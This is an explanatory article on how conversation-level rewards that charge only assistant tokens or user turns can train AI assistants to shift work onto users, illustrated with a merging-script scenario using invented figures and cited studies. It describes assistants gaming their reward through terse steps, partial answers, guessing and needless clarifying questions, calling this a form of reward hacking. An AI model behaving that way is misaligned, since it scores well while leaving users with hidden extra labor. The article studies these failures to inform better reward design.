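# Cost shifting between AI assistants and their users when training charges only one side

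## How assistants are rewarded and charged for a conversation

People use an AI assistant by exchanging messages with a large language model, a program that writes text one small piece at a time. A user might ask for a travel plan or a corrected spreadsheet formula and continue the conversation until they get what they need or give up. Developers can train an assistant on whole conversations instead of single replies by giving each finished conversation a score. The score rises when the task comes out well and, in many designs, falls when the conversation takes a lot of effort. Developers choose which effort to count. A conversation takes effort from both the user and the assistant, so if the score counts only one side's effort, the assistant can raise its score by moving work to the other side. This is called cost shifting when it leaves the two parties worse off in total.

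### Tokens and turns

The usual unit for the assistant's side is the token, a chunk of text that can be a single character, part of a word, a whole word or a punctuation mark. For English, OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* (2026) gives a rule of thumb of three-quarters of a word per token, so a 300-word answer is about 400 tokens. Providers set separate prices for input tokens, which the model reads, and output tokens, which it writes. Many models write out reasoning before the visible answer, and OpenAI bills that reasoning as output even though the user doesn't see it. The term "assistant tokens" covers only the text the user sees, while "hidden tokens" covers reasoning, drafts and calls to tools such as a search engine.

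The user's side is harder to measure and is usually counted in turns. *COLLABLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) defines a turn as one user message together with the model's reply. A user turn is narrower in that it counts only messages from the user after the opening request, so an assistant that does the job straight away uses no user turns, and one that first asks two questions in separate messages uses two. User labor is all the work a conversation leaves to the person, such as reading, typing, checking the answer against a timetable, or redoing a table by hand in another program. Neither count measures it closely, since much of that work doesn't appear in the transcript.

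### How a score changes behavior

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and score. The assistant holds many conversations, a scoring rule gives each one a number, and the training program adjusts the model so that replies from high-scoring conversations become more probable. Nobody has to write down the ideal reply. With a conversation-level reward, the number belongs to the conversation as a whole:

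reward = success term − price × cost

The success term is a score for how well the task came out, for example 1 if the finished code passes its tests and 0 if it fails. The cost is a count taken from the conversation, and the price is how much success one unit of that count is worth.

Suppose training deducts 0.1 from the score for every 100 assistant tokens, and the assistant tries the same task three times. The first attempt succeeds in 200 tokens and scores 0.8. The second succeeds in 600 tokens and scores 0.4. The third fails in 200 tokens and scores −0.2. *MIMESIS* (2026), a paper on simulated users, applies to conversations a common method that compares each attempt with its group's average. The average here is 0.33, so training pushes the model strongly toward the first attempt, barely toward the second and strongly away from the third. Without the deduction, the first two attempts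 would both score 1, and the reward would not favor the shorter one.

The update in *MIMESIS* applies only to the assistant's words. The assistant reads the user's messages as part of the history, and training does not try to make them more or less probable. But a reply that tends to draw a certain kind of message from the user is scored partly on what follows. An assistant can therefore learn to shift work to the user, or to stop asking questions, even if no developer intended it.

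Training takes many conversations, including several attempts at the same task. Recorded chats are a poor substitute because they contain only users' responses to the replies the assistant gave at the time, and training needs responses to new replies. Wu and colleagues call having real people respond to every attempt "costly and impractical", so a second language model plays the user. This user simulator writes the next user message based on the conversation so far and a goal set by the developer.

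### Two bills for one conversation

A reward with only a success term does not penalize length or effort. In *From Task Success to Productive Success*, Imai, İnan and Alikhani (2026) measured the cost of trip-planning sessions with an AI agent as user tokens plus half the agent's tokens. Among completed sessions with the top quality score, the cost ranged from 854 to 60,324, a roughly 70-fold difference. A success term would reward these sessions equally. But when people in the same study wrote summaries of related research, more interaction tended to go with better results (a rank correlation of 0.55). A cost term that is weighted too heavily will therefore cut useful conversation along with the padding.

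One argument for charging is that the provider pays for computing. A model can process the tokens of an incoming message in parallel, but it writes its reply one token at a time, which uses the hardware less efficiently. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) estimates that input tokens should therefore cost about a third as much as output tokens, at least in fairly short conversations. The gap in energy use can be far wider. *The Cost of Context* (2026) reports that in one well-optimized serving program, an output token took roughly 750 to 850 times the energy of an input token. List prices are much closer to the lower estimate. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page (2026) gives $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, a ratio of five.

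Users also spend time reading assistant tokens, and for an ordinary answer that time is worth more than the tokens cost. At Anthropic's listed price, a 400-token answer costs 1.6 cents. Its 300 words take about 75 seconds to read at 240 words a minute. If the reader's time is worth $30 an hour (a figure chosen only for illustration), those 75 seconds are worth about 60 cents.

Suppose the answer is wrong and the user types a 40-word correction. At 40 words a minute, the typing takes a minute, which is worth 50 cents at the same hourly rate. The provider processes the new message, about 53 input tokens, for four hundredths of a cent. The user may also have spent ten minutes discovering the mistake, which cost the provider nothing. A commercial provider has reasons to care about those ten minutes, since annoyed customers leave, but the reward doesn't include them unless someone adds them.

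### The effort of both parties

Psychologists who study conversation faced a version of this accounting problem in the 1980s. In *Referring as a collaborative process*, Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986) seated pairs of students on either side of a screen, each with the same twelve abstract figures cut from black paper. One student, the director, had to get the other, the matcher, to put the figures in the right order, and each pair did this six times. One director first described a figure as a person ice skating with two arms stuck out in front, but by the sixth round called it "the ice skater". Directors used an average of 41 words per figure in the first round and 8 in the last. Matchers also did less work, asking for more description on 36 percent of placements at the start and 3 percent at the end.

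The students often opened with a rough phrase and mended it afterwards, sometimes with the partner's help. This didn't fit older theories, in which a speaker looks for the shortest phrase that will pick out the right object and then says it. To account for it, Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs proposed the principle of least collaborative effort, under which people try to minimize the work that speaker and listener do together, from the first attempt at a reference until both accept it. More care over the first phrase generally means less fixing later, but a speaker who is short of time or cannot tell what the listener will recognize may do better to try something and see how the listener responds. On this view, a clarifying question is worth asking whenever it saves the pair more effort than it takes.

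*Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) lists eleven costs of communicating. Formulation, reception and repair matter most for assistants. Formulation is the speaker's work of deciding what to say, which is hard for a customer in a hardware shop who needs a part but does not know its name. Reception is the other person's work of listening or reading, and sometimes waiting. A friend's six-paragraph email about where to have lunch demands a lot of it. Repair is the work of correcting a misunderstanding, and both people share it. If they agree to meet "at the station" in a town with two stations, they may need two phone calls and a taxi to find each other.

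One cost can often replace another. Adding one word to say "the north station" would have avoided the taxi ride. Clark and Brennan point out that the medium matters too. In speech, a listener can break in as soon as something sounds wrong. Corrections by letter or email are slower and take more effort, so writers have more reason to get the message right first. A typed chat with an assistant is often closer to email, because the assistant can write three pages based on a mistaken assumption before the user objects.

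Imai and colleagues apply these categories to AI assistants. They use the user's tokens as a proxy for formulation and the assistant's tokens as a proxy for reception. Typing is a separate category in the 1991 scheme, called production, but a token count combines it with formulation. For the user, repair means noticing that an answer is wrong, explaining what is wrong and getting it corrected. They don't count repair separately, because each round of correction adds tokens to the conversation. They also warn that an agent can look helpful while it moves much of the work of reaching an understanding onto the user.

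Whether people minimize joint effort is disputed. Davies (2006) coded dialogues for the effort that speakers put into their utterances and found stronger support for least individual effort, on which each speaker saves their own trouble, than for least joint effort. That would be a serious problem for the principle as psychology, but it matters much less for reward design, since a developer can charge for joint effort whether or not people naturally minimize it.

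### Success minus cost in spoken dialogue systems

Engineers had a formula for combining success and cost well before language models could hold a conversation. Walker, Litman and colleagues, in *PARADISE* (1997), set out a method for scoring spoken dialogue systems, such as the automated services that read out train times:

Performance = α·N(κ) − Σ wᵢ·N(cᵢ)

Here κ (kappa) is task success. It measures how well the facts exchanged in a set of dialogues, such as a train's departure city and time, match the correct ones, after correcting for chance matches. Each cᵢ is a cost, such as the number of utterances, the elapsed time, or the number of utterances spent on repair. The function N rescales each measure by its own average and spread so that seconds and utterances can be added. To set the weights α and wᵢ, the evaluator collects satisfaction ratings from real or test users and uses linear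 regression to find the weights that best predict them.

Walker and colleagues illustrate the method with two systems that each find the same evening train from Turin to Milan. System A confirms what it has heard with yes-or-no questions and takes 23 utterances. System B includes its guess in the next question, asking what time the user wants to leave "from Merano". The user corrects the city and gives the time in the same reply, and the dialogue takes 10 utterances. Across sixteen invented users, A has a better average success score (0.83 against 0.66) but a worse satisfaction rating (2 against 3.5). The regression gives success a weight of 0.40 and repair utterances a weight of 0.78, which puts B ahead by 0.44 to −0.44. The invented data can't establish that people mind repairs more than failures, and even within them the difference between the systems is not statistically significant by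 the usual standard (p < .07). They do show how a system that succeeds less often can score higher when repairs count against the score.

The utterance counts in PARADISE include the user's words as well as the system's, so a cost term that covered both sides was available early on. *PARADISE* used its score for evaluation. *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Dialogue Strategy Selection* (2011) used a PARADISE score as the reward for training ELVIS, a spoken email system. Seventy-three people each carried out three email tasks, and the researchers used the resulting 219 dialogues to train the system's choices among a few strategies, such as different ways of summarizing a folder.

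A developer who trains an assistant today can follow that example and use a joint cost, which counts both sides of the conversation. A one-sided penalty is simpler. A penalty on assistant tokens lowers the assistant's reward for every word it writes, but not for the time the user spends typing, checking and making corrections. If the penalty is on user turns instead, each further message from the user lowers the reward, but the assistant can write at any length and make any assumption without increasing the penalty.

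## When a lower bill means cost shifting

*The Making of the Institutional Theory of Social Costs* (Berger, 2013) traces the term "cost shifting" to the economist John Maurice Clark, who wrote in the 1920s about costs that continue whether or not a firm produces anything. A firm that lays off workers when sales fall removes their wages from its accounts, but the workers still have living expenses, which they or the public must now pay. Clark wanted a second kind of accounting that would record such costs no matter who paid them.

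A reward that penalizes only one side's costs leaves out the other side's, as the firm's accounts do. But a shorter answer can also simply be better, so a definition of cost shifting has to distinguish shifting a cost from eliminating it.

### Two conditions

Let S be the success term, a the number of assistant tokens and u the user labor in minutes. Training raises the reward

R = S − pₐ·a − pᵤ·u

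where pₐ and pᵤ are the prices the developer charges. The real value of the conversation to the user and the provider together is

W = S − cₐ·a − cᵤ·u

where cₐ and cᵤ are the real costs. Reading time belongs to u, so cₐ covers only the provider's computing. At a real cost of 0.02 per minute, fifty minutes of the user's time cancel out one complete success.

A penalty on assistant tokens alone sets pᵤ to zero. Now suppose the assistant changes its behavior so that a falls and u rises. Write Δ for the change in a quantity and |Δa| for the size of the drop in tokens. The reward goes up when

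pₐ·|Δa| > −ΔS

that is, when the saving on tokens exceeds any loss of success. Call this the reward condition. The real value goes down when

cᵤ·Δu > ΔS + cₐ·|Δa|

that is, when the user's extra work costs more than the gain in success and the real saving on tokens put together. Call this the harm condition. The change is cost shifting if it meets both.

Pricing tokens correctly doesn't prevent cost shifting. Together, the two conditions require ΔS to lie between −pₐ·|Δa| and cᵤ·Δu − cₐ·|Δa|. If the developer charges exactly what tokens cost, so that pₐ equals cₐ, the gap between those limits is cᵤ·Δu, the full value of the extra labor that the penalty leaves out, and it closes only if that labor is worth nothing.

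A penalty on user turns works the same way. The reward rises when the reduction in the penalty outweighs the loss of success, and the harm condition again compares the two parties' losses with their gains. But a user can fix a wrong answer without taking another turn, so the user may do more work even when the number of turns falls.

Cost shifting is a special case of reward hacking. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls two reward functions hackable if they rank some pair of behaviors in opposite orders. Its example is a household robot with three rooms to clean, each worth 1 to the owner. If the reward counts only the attic, the robot scores more for cleaning the attic than for cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen, though the owner would rather have two clean rooms than one. If the reward omits only the kitchen, this reversal cannot happen.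 Roughly, an omission is safe if everything omitted matters no more in total than any single thing the reward includes. Omitting user labor easily fails that test, because it is often the largest cost in the conversation.

Skalse and colleagues also prove that if an agent can choose freely among all behaviors, including random mixtures of them, two rewards avoid every reversal only when they rank all behaviors identically or one of them is constant. For a finite list of behaviors, a safe but different reward does exist. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a corrected version of this second theorem, which requires the behaviors to differ from one another in more than one direction. The first theorem is more relevant to a language model, which can mix its replies in endless ways, and it applies to a joint cost with slightly wrong prices as much as to a one-sided penalty. It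 doesn't establish how much harm a reversal does or whether training will lead to one.

### One request, five ways to handle it

Suppose a user attaches twelve monthly sales spreadsheets and asks for a script that merges them. Some customers appear in several files, and the user wants their amounts added together but doesn't say so. A script that kept only each customer's latest entry would run without an error and give the wrong totals.

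The assistant could handle the request in any of these ways:

- **Ask once:** it asks what to do with repeated customers, then writes the script.
- **Guess:** it writes the script straight away on an assumption. Some users notice wrong totals and fix them by hand, and others never notice.
- **Terse steps:** it names one step at a time in a line or two, and the user writes the code.
- **Skeleton:** it writes an outline of the script with blanks for the user to fill in.
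- **Question by question:** it asks four questions in four messages, three of them about things it could have looked up in the files, such as column names. It then writes a shorter script that relies on the answers.

Success is the share of users who end up with a correct merged file, and the other figures are averages. All the figures are made up.

| Policy | Success | Assistant tokens | User turns | User minutes |
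|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask once | 0.95 | 650 | 1 | 4 |
| Guess | 0.75 | 600 | 0 | 7 |
| Terse steps | 0.90 | 160 | 3 | 25 |
| Skeleton | 0.90 | 260 | 2 | 15 |
| Question by question | 0.95 | 400 | 4 | 12 |

The next table scores each policy under four possible charges, with the winner in bold.

| Policy | 0.5 per 1,000 tokens | 0.25 per user turn | 0.5 per 1,000 tokens and 0.02 per minute | 0.5 per 1,000 tokens and 0.01 per minute |
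|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask once | 0.625 | 0.70 | **0.545** | 0.585 |
| Guess | 0.45 | **0.75** | 0.31 | 0.38 |
| Terse steps | **0.82** | 0.15 | 0.32 | 0.57 |
| Skeleton | 0.77 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.62 |
| Question by question | 0.75 | −0.05 | 0.51 | **0.63** |

If the real costs are 0.5 per 1,000 tokens and 0.02 per minute, the column with those prices also gives each policy's real value W.

When training charges only for tokens, terse steps earn the highest reward. Compared with asking once, they save 490 tokens, worth 0.245, and reduce success by 0.05. That net gain of 0.195 meets the reward condition. But they also add 21 minutes of user labor, worth 0.42, which exceeds the gain, so they meet the harm condition too. The reward rises from 0.625 to 0.82, while the real value falls from 0.545 to 0.32.

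A lighter token charge wouldn't fix this, because no charge on tokens alone makes asking once the best policy. Asking question by question succeeds exactly as often and uses fewer tokens, so it scores higher at any charge above zero. Above about 0.21 per 1,000 tokens, terse steps score higher still.

When only user turns are charged, guessing scores higher than asking, 0.75 to 0.70. Guessing avoids the one turn that the question would have taken, and the 0.25 charge for that turn is larger than the 0.20 of success lost by guessing. Yet the user works longer when the assistant guesses, seven minutes instead of four. Here a lighter charge does help, because asking once scores higher at any charge below 0.20 per turn. But that limit equals the success lost by guessing, so it falls when the question matters less. If the unstated requirement mattered to only one user in twenty, a charge of 0.05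 per turn would be enough to favor guessing.

When training charges for both tokens and minutes at their real costs, asking once scores highest. But a two-sided charge can still favor the wrong policy if the price per minute is too low. At 0.01 per minute, half the real cost, asking question by question wins with 0.63. If p is the price per minute, asking once scores 0.625 − 4p and asking question by question scores 0.75 − 12p, so they are equal when 8p = 0.125, or p is about 0.0156. As p rises from zero, the best policy is first terse steps, then the skeleton from 0.005, then question by question from about 0.0067, and asking once only above 0.0156. Each switch removes the policy that puts the most work on the user, but a developer who stops raising p too early still gets an assistant that makes people open spreadsheets it could have read.

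The last threshold depends only on the ratio between the price of tokens and the price of the user's time, because the two policies succeed equally often. Asking once saves eight minutes and the other policy saves 250 tokens, so asking once wins if 1,000 tokens cost less than 32 minutes of the user's time. Every joint cost has to set such an exchange rate. At the list price and hourly rate used earlier, 1,000 tokens cost only as much as about five seconds of the user's time. If 0.02 of success is worth 50 cents, the real token cost is 0.0016 per 1,000 instead of 0.5, and moving from asking once to terse steps loses about 0.47 of value instead of 0.225. The example's high token cost therefore understates the loss from cost shifting at those prices.

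Whether a policy counts as cost shifting also depends on how much the user's time is worth. If a user's minute really is worth 0.01, question by question is the better policy for the pair, and choosing it is not cost shifting. The same transcript can be a loss for a user whose time is worth more.

### Savings, delegation and failure

A charge on tokens does what the developer wants when it leads the assistant to cut padding. If the assistant cuts 200 tokens of needless introduction from its answer, the user has about 150 fewer words to read, which saves some 40 seconds, and the task is just as likely to succeed.

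Under this charge, the model gains the same 0.1 for removing 200 tokens of explanation that the user needed. *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026) describes this problem in a recommendation model that reasons before it suggests a search query. Short reasoning can mean that it was easy to tell what the user wanted, or that the model ignored the input and fell back on a popular query. Long reasoning may be repetitive or may contain a necessary step. Rewarding an exact target length also fails, since the model can fill the allowance with repetition. The paper concludes that short reasoning has no value unless the query is still good.

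Training may well produce real savings at first and shift costs later. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a robot whose instructions cover only some of the things its owner values, in a world where more of one thing means less of another. They prove that if the robot's optimization settles, everything the instructions omit ends up at its lowest possible level. Otherwise, the robot could still trade a little of it for more of something the instructions cover. In their example of a content feed with four valued qualities, optimizing a reward that covers any two of them first raises the total value and then lowers it.

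For an assistant under a token charge, the unmentioned quality is the user's free time. Removing padding doesn't hurt the user, but once the padding is gone, many of the remaining tokens save the user work. The theorem exaggerates the danger in one respect, because the success term limits how much work the assistant can shift to the user. A user who gives up in frustration produces a failed task. But users can lose a lot of time before they give up. In the example, the users who got terse steps worked for 25 minutes and still succeeded nine times in ten.

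Some user labor is necessary. Clark raised a similar point about his fellow economist K. William Kapp's long list of costs that private firms impose on society. Berger quotes a review in which Clark asked whether some of them were really costs of modern production under any form of organization. Likewise, no assistant can know how this user wants repeated customers treated, so the user has to say. Zeng, Das and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Collaborative Theory of Mind*. Their assistant predicts how the user will react to a draft and revises it before showing it, which works for a misread instruction or a forgotten format. When only the user knows the missing fact, they argue, revising on a prediction would make the assistant overconfident, and it should ask.

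A question of this kind is efficient delegation, and Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, give a way to calculate whether it is worth asking. The assistant estimates how well its best action would turn out if it acted now, and how well it would turn out on average after hearing the answer:

net value of a question = expected result after the answer − expected result now − cost of asking

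It asks the question with the highest net value, as long as that value is above zero. In the script example, asking about repeated customers raises success by 0.20. It also uses 50 more tokens, which subtracts 0.025, and saves the user three minutes, which adds 0.06, because answering is quicker than repairing the script. The net value is 0.235. A question's value depends on the stakes as well as the uncertainty. In Dong and colleagues' tests, a correct guess at an animal earned 1 point and a correct medical diagnosis earned 10, so a question that raised the chance of being right by ten percentage points was worth 0.1 points in the animal game and 1 point in the medical one. Their method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions.

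A question can be inefficient even when the user is able to answer it. *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) classifies questions by how much work the user must do to answer them. For a programming task, a question is low-effort if the user's full description of the problem contains the answer, and high-effort if the user would have to inspect or debug code to find it. By that test, the question about repeated customers is low-effort, but the question about column names is high-effort because it makes the user do reading that the assistant should do.

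In teaching, the user's labor may even be the purpose. Imai and colleagues point out that giving a student the correct answer at once keeps the interaction short but defeats the aim of learning. If the merging script were a student's homework, a skeleton with blanks could be the best reply. The skeleton would then have a higher S in W, provided the success term measures what the student can do afterwards and not just whether the script runs.

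Failure differs from both because nobody takes over the work. Suppose the assistant replies in 20 tokens that it can't write scripts, and the user gives up. The assistant has used fewer tokens, but the value of the task is lost instead of turning into user labor. With a penalty of 0.5 per 1,000 tokens, this reply scores −0.01, so training would discourage it. It would score higher than asking once only if the penalty rose above about 1.5 per 1,000 tokens. An assistant that is too weak to write the script may leave the user with 25 minutes of work, but that isn't cost shifting either, because cost shifting is a comparison between two things the assistant could have done, and this assistant had no better option.

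Real cases can combine failure with cost shifting. When the assistant guesses instead of asking once, the pair loses 0.235. The lower success rate accounts for 0.20 of that and the extra minutes for 0.06, less 0.025 saved on tokens. With terse steps, most of the loss comes from extra labor, which accounts for 0.42, while lower success accounts for 0.05, less 0.245 saved on tokens. A developer who watched only success rates would notice the guessing but could easily overlook the terse steps.

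### Whether a good success term is enough

A skeptic could argue that the penalties are the whole problem. If the developer measures success well and imposes no penalties, no policy gains by cutting tokens or avoiding questions.

Economics offers a strong argument that a developer who can't penalize an assistant for the labor it leaves to users should hesitate to penalize it for tokens. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) considers a worker with several duties, only some of which the employer can measure. Paying for the measured duties draws attention away from the others. If schools pay teachers by their students' test scores, for example, teachers may neglect curiosity and creative thinking to drill the basic skills on the test. The paper shows that the best contract can be a fixed wage, even when one duty is easy to measure and the worker responds strongly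 to pay. The case for rewarding any one activity weakens as the activities that compete with it become harder to measure. User labor is hard to measure, which weakens the case for rewarding an assistant for saving tokens, even though tokens are easy to count.

In the script example too, a one-sided penalty at those levels is worse than none. With no penalty, asking once and asking question by question tie at 0.95, and their real values are 0.545 and 0.51. The policies that win under the one-sided penalties have real values of only 0.32 and 0.31.

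But a tie is also a failure of the reward, because one of the tied policies takes four minutes of the user's time and the other takes twelve, and training on success doesn't favor the shorter one. Sun and colleagues found a similar gap when they trained a model, using a user simulator, to take vague requests and locate the functions in a codebase that needed editing. Trained on success alone, the model scored 56.8 on accuracy, against 56.3 for a version whose reward also covered user effort and the user's stated preferences. But only 42 percent of its sessions were low-effort for the user, compared with 76 percent for the other version and 44 percent before any training. On a web research task the difference was smaller, 40 percent against 48. The effort measure isn't independent of success, since a wrong solution offered without any question also counts as high-effort. But accuracy on the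 coding task was nearly identical, so extra failures can't explain most of the gap there. Without the effort reward, the model also asked more and more questions that the user either couldn't answer or would have had to investigate.

The results from Zeng and colleagues give the skeptic more support. They trained their assistant with and without a charge for effort that covered turns and visible text on both sides. Dropping the charge raised the share of math problems solved from 79.6 to 82.2 percent and the share of coding tests passed from 51.1 to 54.4 percent. The charge was worth at most one percentage point of task score, so the version trained without it had higher measured scores in math and coding even after subtracting the charge. However, the differences are small enough to be sampling error, and that version wrote 61 percent more visible text in math and 15 percent more in coding.

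Writing is the clearer case. Without the charge, the score for overlap with a reference document barely moved, from 19.1 to 19.2, while visible text grew by 45 percent and the number of user replies rose from 3.9 to 5. The success term did not limit length, so every conversation continued until it reached the fixed cap of six assistant turns.

The skeptic might answer that a proper measure of success would include the user's trouble. If it weighted that trouble accurately, a separate charge for user labor would indeed be redundant, but the measure would then itself be a joint cost, and the developer would still have to find a way to measure the labor. A more detailed measure of the result would not capture it. Walker and colleagues suggested that a train timetable system could earn a higher success score for finding an express instead of a local train, but that score would be the same whether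 the user spent one minute or ten finding the train.

Users know how much work a conversation took, but their ratings may not reflect it. Imai and colleagues compared sessions of similar quality and found that, of six kinds of rating, only overall satisfaction fell reliably as the interaction took more work, and the link was weak (a correlation of −0.24). Ratings of outcome quality, communication, speed and effectiveness showed no reliable connection with the amount of work. In the study's 42 data visualization sessions, people were more confident in their result when the session had taken more work (a correlation of 0.41). The study can't show that the extra work caused the confidence, but a developer who used that rating as the success term could end up rewarding the assistant for making people work harder.

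## Charging only for assistant tokens: work left to the user

A penalty on assistant tokens rewards the assistant for leaving work to the user if the user's labor carries no penalty and the success term gives credit for a task that the user finished.

Penalizing models for the length of their output is common practice. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes the usual length penalty as a deduction from a score for verifiably correct answers. *FrogNano* (2026), a report on a small coding agent, gives a successful run a reward of 1 if the agent generated no more than N tokens. For a larger number n, the reward is 1 − α ln(n/N), so each doubling beyond N lowers it by the same amount. Failed runs score zero regardless of length. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a capped penalty on reasoning tokens that is heavier at lower "effort" settings.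 All of these penalties count only what the model writes.

Assistants less often get credit for the user's work. A test suite that runs an agent's own program gives no credit for advice on how someone else might write it. But a developer who trains on whole conversations may score the user's outcome, such as whether the merged file was correct or whether a customer's printer ended up working. The user's work then raises the assistant's score.

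*Not All Tokens Matter* (2025) derives the best length under a fixed charge on reasoning. If accuracy rises with length and then levels off, the reward peaks where the accuracy gained from one more token equals the charge for that token, which is always before accuracy levels off. The peak comes even earlier when a user can finish the job, because the user will do some of what the next token would have achieved.

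Suppose a finished job earns a reward of 1, and training subtracts 0.05 for every block of 100 tokens the assistant writes. Each block halves the chance that the job is still unfinished. If users never finish any jobs, the assistant should write four blocks. The fourth lowers the chance of an unfinished job from 12.5 to 6.25 percent, a gain of 0.0625, while a fifth would gain only 0.031. If users complete half of the unfinished jobs, each block gains half as much, so the fourth block's gain is smaller than its penalty.

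| Unfinished jobs that users complete | Best reply length in tokens | Jobs the assistant leaves unfinished | Final success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | 6% | 94% |
| Half | 300 | 12.5% | 94% |
| Three quarters | 200 | 25% | 94% |
| Seven eighths | 100 | 50% | 94% |
| Fifteen sixteenths | 0 | 100% | 94% |

Final success is identical in every row, even the last, where users do all the work. A developer who tracked only success and reply length would therefore see replies get shorter with no apparent downside. Success stays exactly constant only because of the halving assumption, but whenever extra tokens bring diminishing returns, the assistant gains less from doing work that users can and will finish, and a simulated user that never tires will finish a great deal of it.

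Some penalties could make this worse. The survey describes an Adaptive Length Penalty, which samples several attempts at each prompt and penalizes each token more heavily when most of them succeed, assuming that the prompt is easy. In a conversation, most attempts might succeed because the users are diligent, and the penalty would then be heaviest where users already do the most work.

### Terse steps

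The user asks for a result, and the assistant replies with brief instructions for producing it. The assistant saves the tokens it would have spent on the result, and the user does the work in an editor or spreadsheet. The transcript doesn't record that work and may show only a "thanks" after the instructions.

The Model Spec, OpenAI's rules for how its assistants should behave, states that an assistant should take on laborious tasks "without complaint or hesitation" (OpenAI, 2025). In its example, a user wants a list of every week between late November 2023 and early May 2024, which comes to 23 lines. OpenAI rejects a reply that offers to give the number of weeks and suggests a date calculator or a programming tool for the rest, and accepts one that writes out the list.

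But terse steps are often the right answer. Someone who asks how to reset a router needs a few short lines, because only they can press the button. The assistant has offloaded a step onto the user if it could have carried out that step with the files and tools it had, and the user wanted the result more than the method.

When only the user can act, a few more words are worth adding if they save the user more time than they take to read. For example, "Hold the reset button for ten seconds" takes about a second longer to read than "hold the reset button", but it spares the user several failed attempts.

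### Partial answers

An assistant charged only for its own tokens can save them by leaving out some of the work, often the long and repetitive parts, sometimes with a note such as "fill in the rest". The user then has to read enough of the surrounding work to know what will fit before writing the missing parts. If a third of the code is missing, the user can therefore be left with more than a third of the labor.

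In another example, from the Model Spec, a user asks the assistant to rename all the variables in a file too long for one reply. OpenAI rejects a reply that abbreviates some portions, "which you can then fill in". It accepts one that delivers the first part in full and asks the user to type "continue", or just "c", for the next. Both replies leave something to the user, but typing one letter takes far less effort than renaming the variables in the abbreviated portions by hand.

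An omission is welcome if the user can fill the gap by copying something they already have. When the assistant changes one function in a 400-line program, it can show only that function and let the user paste it in. OpenAI also approves of leaving out installation instructions that the assistant gave in its previous message. But if the user has to compose something new that the assistant could have written, the assistant has used fewer tokens by leaving the user more work.

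### Clarification rounds

An assistant can also ask questions until the user has supplied most of the design. A question takes perhaps 15 tokens, while working out the answer, drafting two versions or handling both cases could take hundreds. The user has to think through and type each reply, and may have to search for information first.

A charge on hidden tokens strengthens this incentive. Opening twelve spreadsheets to read their column names takes tool calls and some reasoning, while asking the user for the names takes a dozen words. If training charges for everything the model generates, the model gets the same information for a smaller charge by having the user open the files.

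A question is worth asking if the assistant couldn't have found the answer itself and different answers would lead to different results. Under OpenAI's similar rules, the assistant should first try to fill gaps from the context or from trusted sources, such as a file search, and ask only if it is still uncertain. For small matters, it may do better to state an assumption that the user can correct. So it should ask about shared memories before writing a Valentine's card to the user's husband, but if asked for popular colleges in Rochester, it should list those in Rochester, New York, and offer to cover another Rochester if the user meant that.

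The number of questions an assistant asks is a poor measure of the user's work. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) reports a study in which 76 people completed 456 rounds with either a trained clarifying assistant or its untrained base. With the trained assistant, people answered an average of 2.81 questions per round instead of 4.90, and the results matched the reference more closely. After statistical adjustment, each question was about 21 words longer and each answer about 17 words longer, but rounds took 440 seconds instead of 534. A penalty on assistant tokens would have penalized each of those longer questions more, even though the rounds containing them took less time.

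Extra rounds may also change how long users spend reviewing responses. The experiment in *Is That Clear?* (2026) found that people who had answered clarifying questions spent less time reviewing responses, whether or not the responses were correct. Within that group, review time did not differ significantly between responses that respected the user's constraints and responses that violated them. Quicker review saves the user work when the response is right, but when it is wrong, the user may find the mistake only after relying on it and then have to fix it outside the conversation.

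### Grading only the assistant's own work

A developer can remove much of the incentive to leave work to the user by grading the assistant's work before the user changes it. Zeng and colleagues do this in math by requiring one of the assistant's visible messages to contain the correct final answer. In coding, they run unit tests on the program the assistant submits, and in writing, they apply the overlap score to the document it submits.

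A skeleton would fail such a grader's tests, and so would a list of steps, because it isn't a program. In the earlier script example, the score for terse steps would fall from 0.82 to −0.08 and the skeleton's from 0.77 to −0.13, but asking question by question would keep its 0.75 and still score higher than asking once.

Training doesn't eliminate the extra rounds because the assistant's final work is complete, and the tests give the same result whether the assistant found the column names or the user typed them. In the extreme case, the user explains the whole solution and the assistant copies it out. Zeng and colleagues guard against this in math by forbidding the simulated user to reveal the reference answer, but the assistant can still leave smaller pieces of work to the user.

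The grader also has to check the whole job. If it checks only that code compiles, a function that does nothing can pass. But the assistant should leave some gaps for the user. A configuration file with a blank for the user's password would fail a test that tried to run it, so a developer would have to supply a dummy password during testing. Otherwise, the grader would penalize the assistant for correctly leaving the password to the user.

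### Whether short answers save reading

One objection is that a charge on assistant tokens already protects users' time, because they have to read whatever the assistant writes. OpenAI gives this as a reason for brevity, saying that redundant text wastes developers' money and the time users spend waiting and reading.

The objection holds for text that nobody needs, but not for text that the user would otherwise have to write. At the reading and typing speeds used earlier, 300 words take 75 seconds to read and seven and a half minutes to type, which is six times as long. Leaving out a passage therefore increases the user's total time on average if they would have to write it themselves in more than one case in six. The threshold is even lower when users need time to think about what to write, or when they skim, since skipping an unneeded passage takes only a few seconds.

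The result changes if the user can ask for more. Typing "please show the full version" takes about eight seconds. If we ignore the wait for a second reply, a short answer with an offer of detail saves the user time unless they would request the detail more than about 90% of the time. Giving a summary first and the full version on request therefore serves the user well. But a charge on assistant tokens also applies to the second reply, so it discourages the assistant from writing the full version when the user asks for it.

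In the script example, terse steps take the user 21 minutes longer even after subtracting the reading time they save. The 490 tokens they save would take about a minute and a half to read as ordinary prose, and many users would run a finished script without reading it.

Checking is a harder problem for the comparison. A long answer may take far more time to verify than to read, and Imai and colleagues acknowledge that their token-based cost doesn't directly measure the effort of judging whether an answer is correct. Three pages of legal analysis may take a careful user an hour to check. A shorter analysis could reduce that time, depending on what the assistant cuts. Removing a repeated argument makes checking easier, but removing the references also saves tokens and makes checking much harder.

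### Omissions without a known penalty

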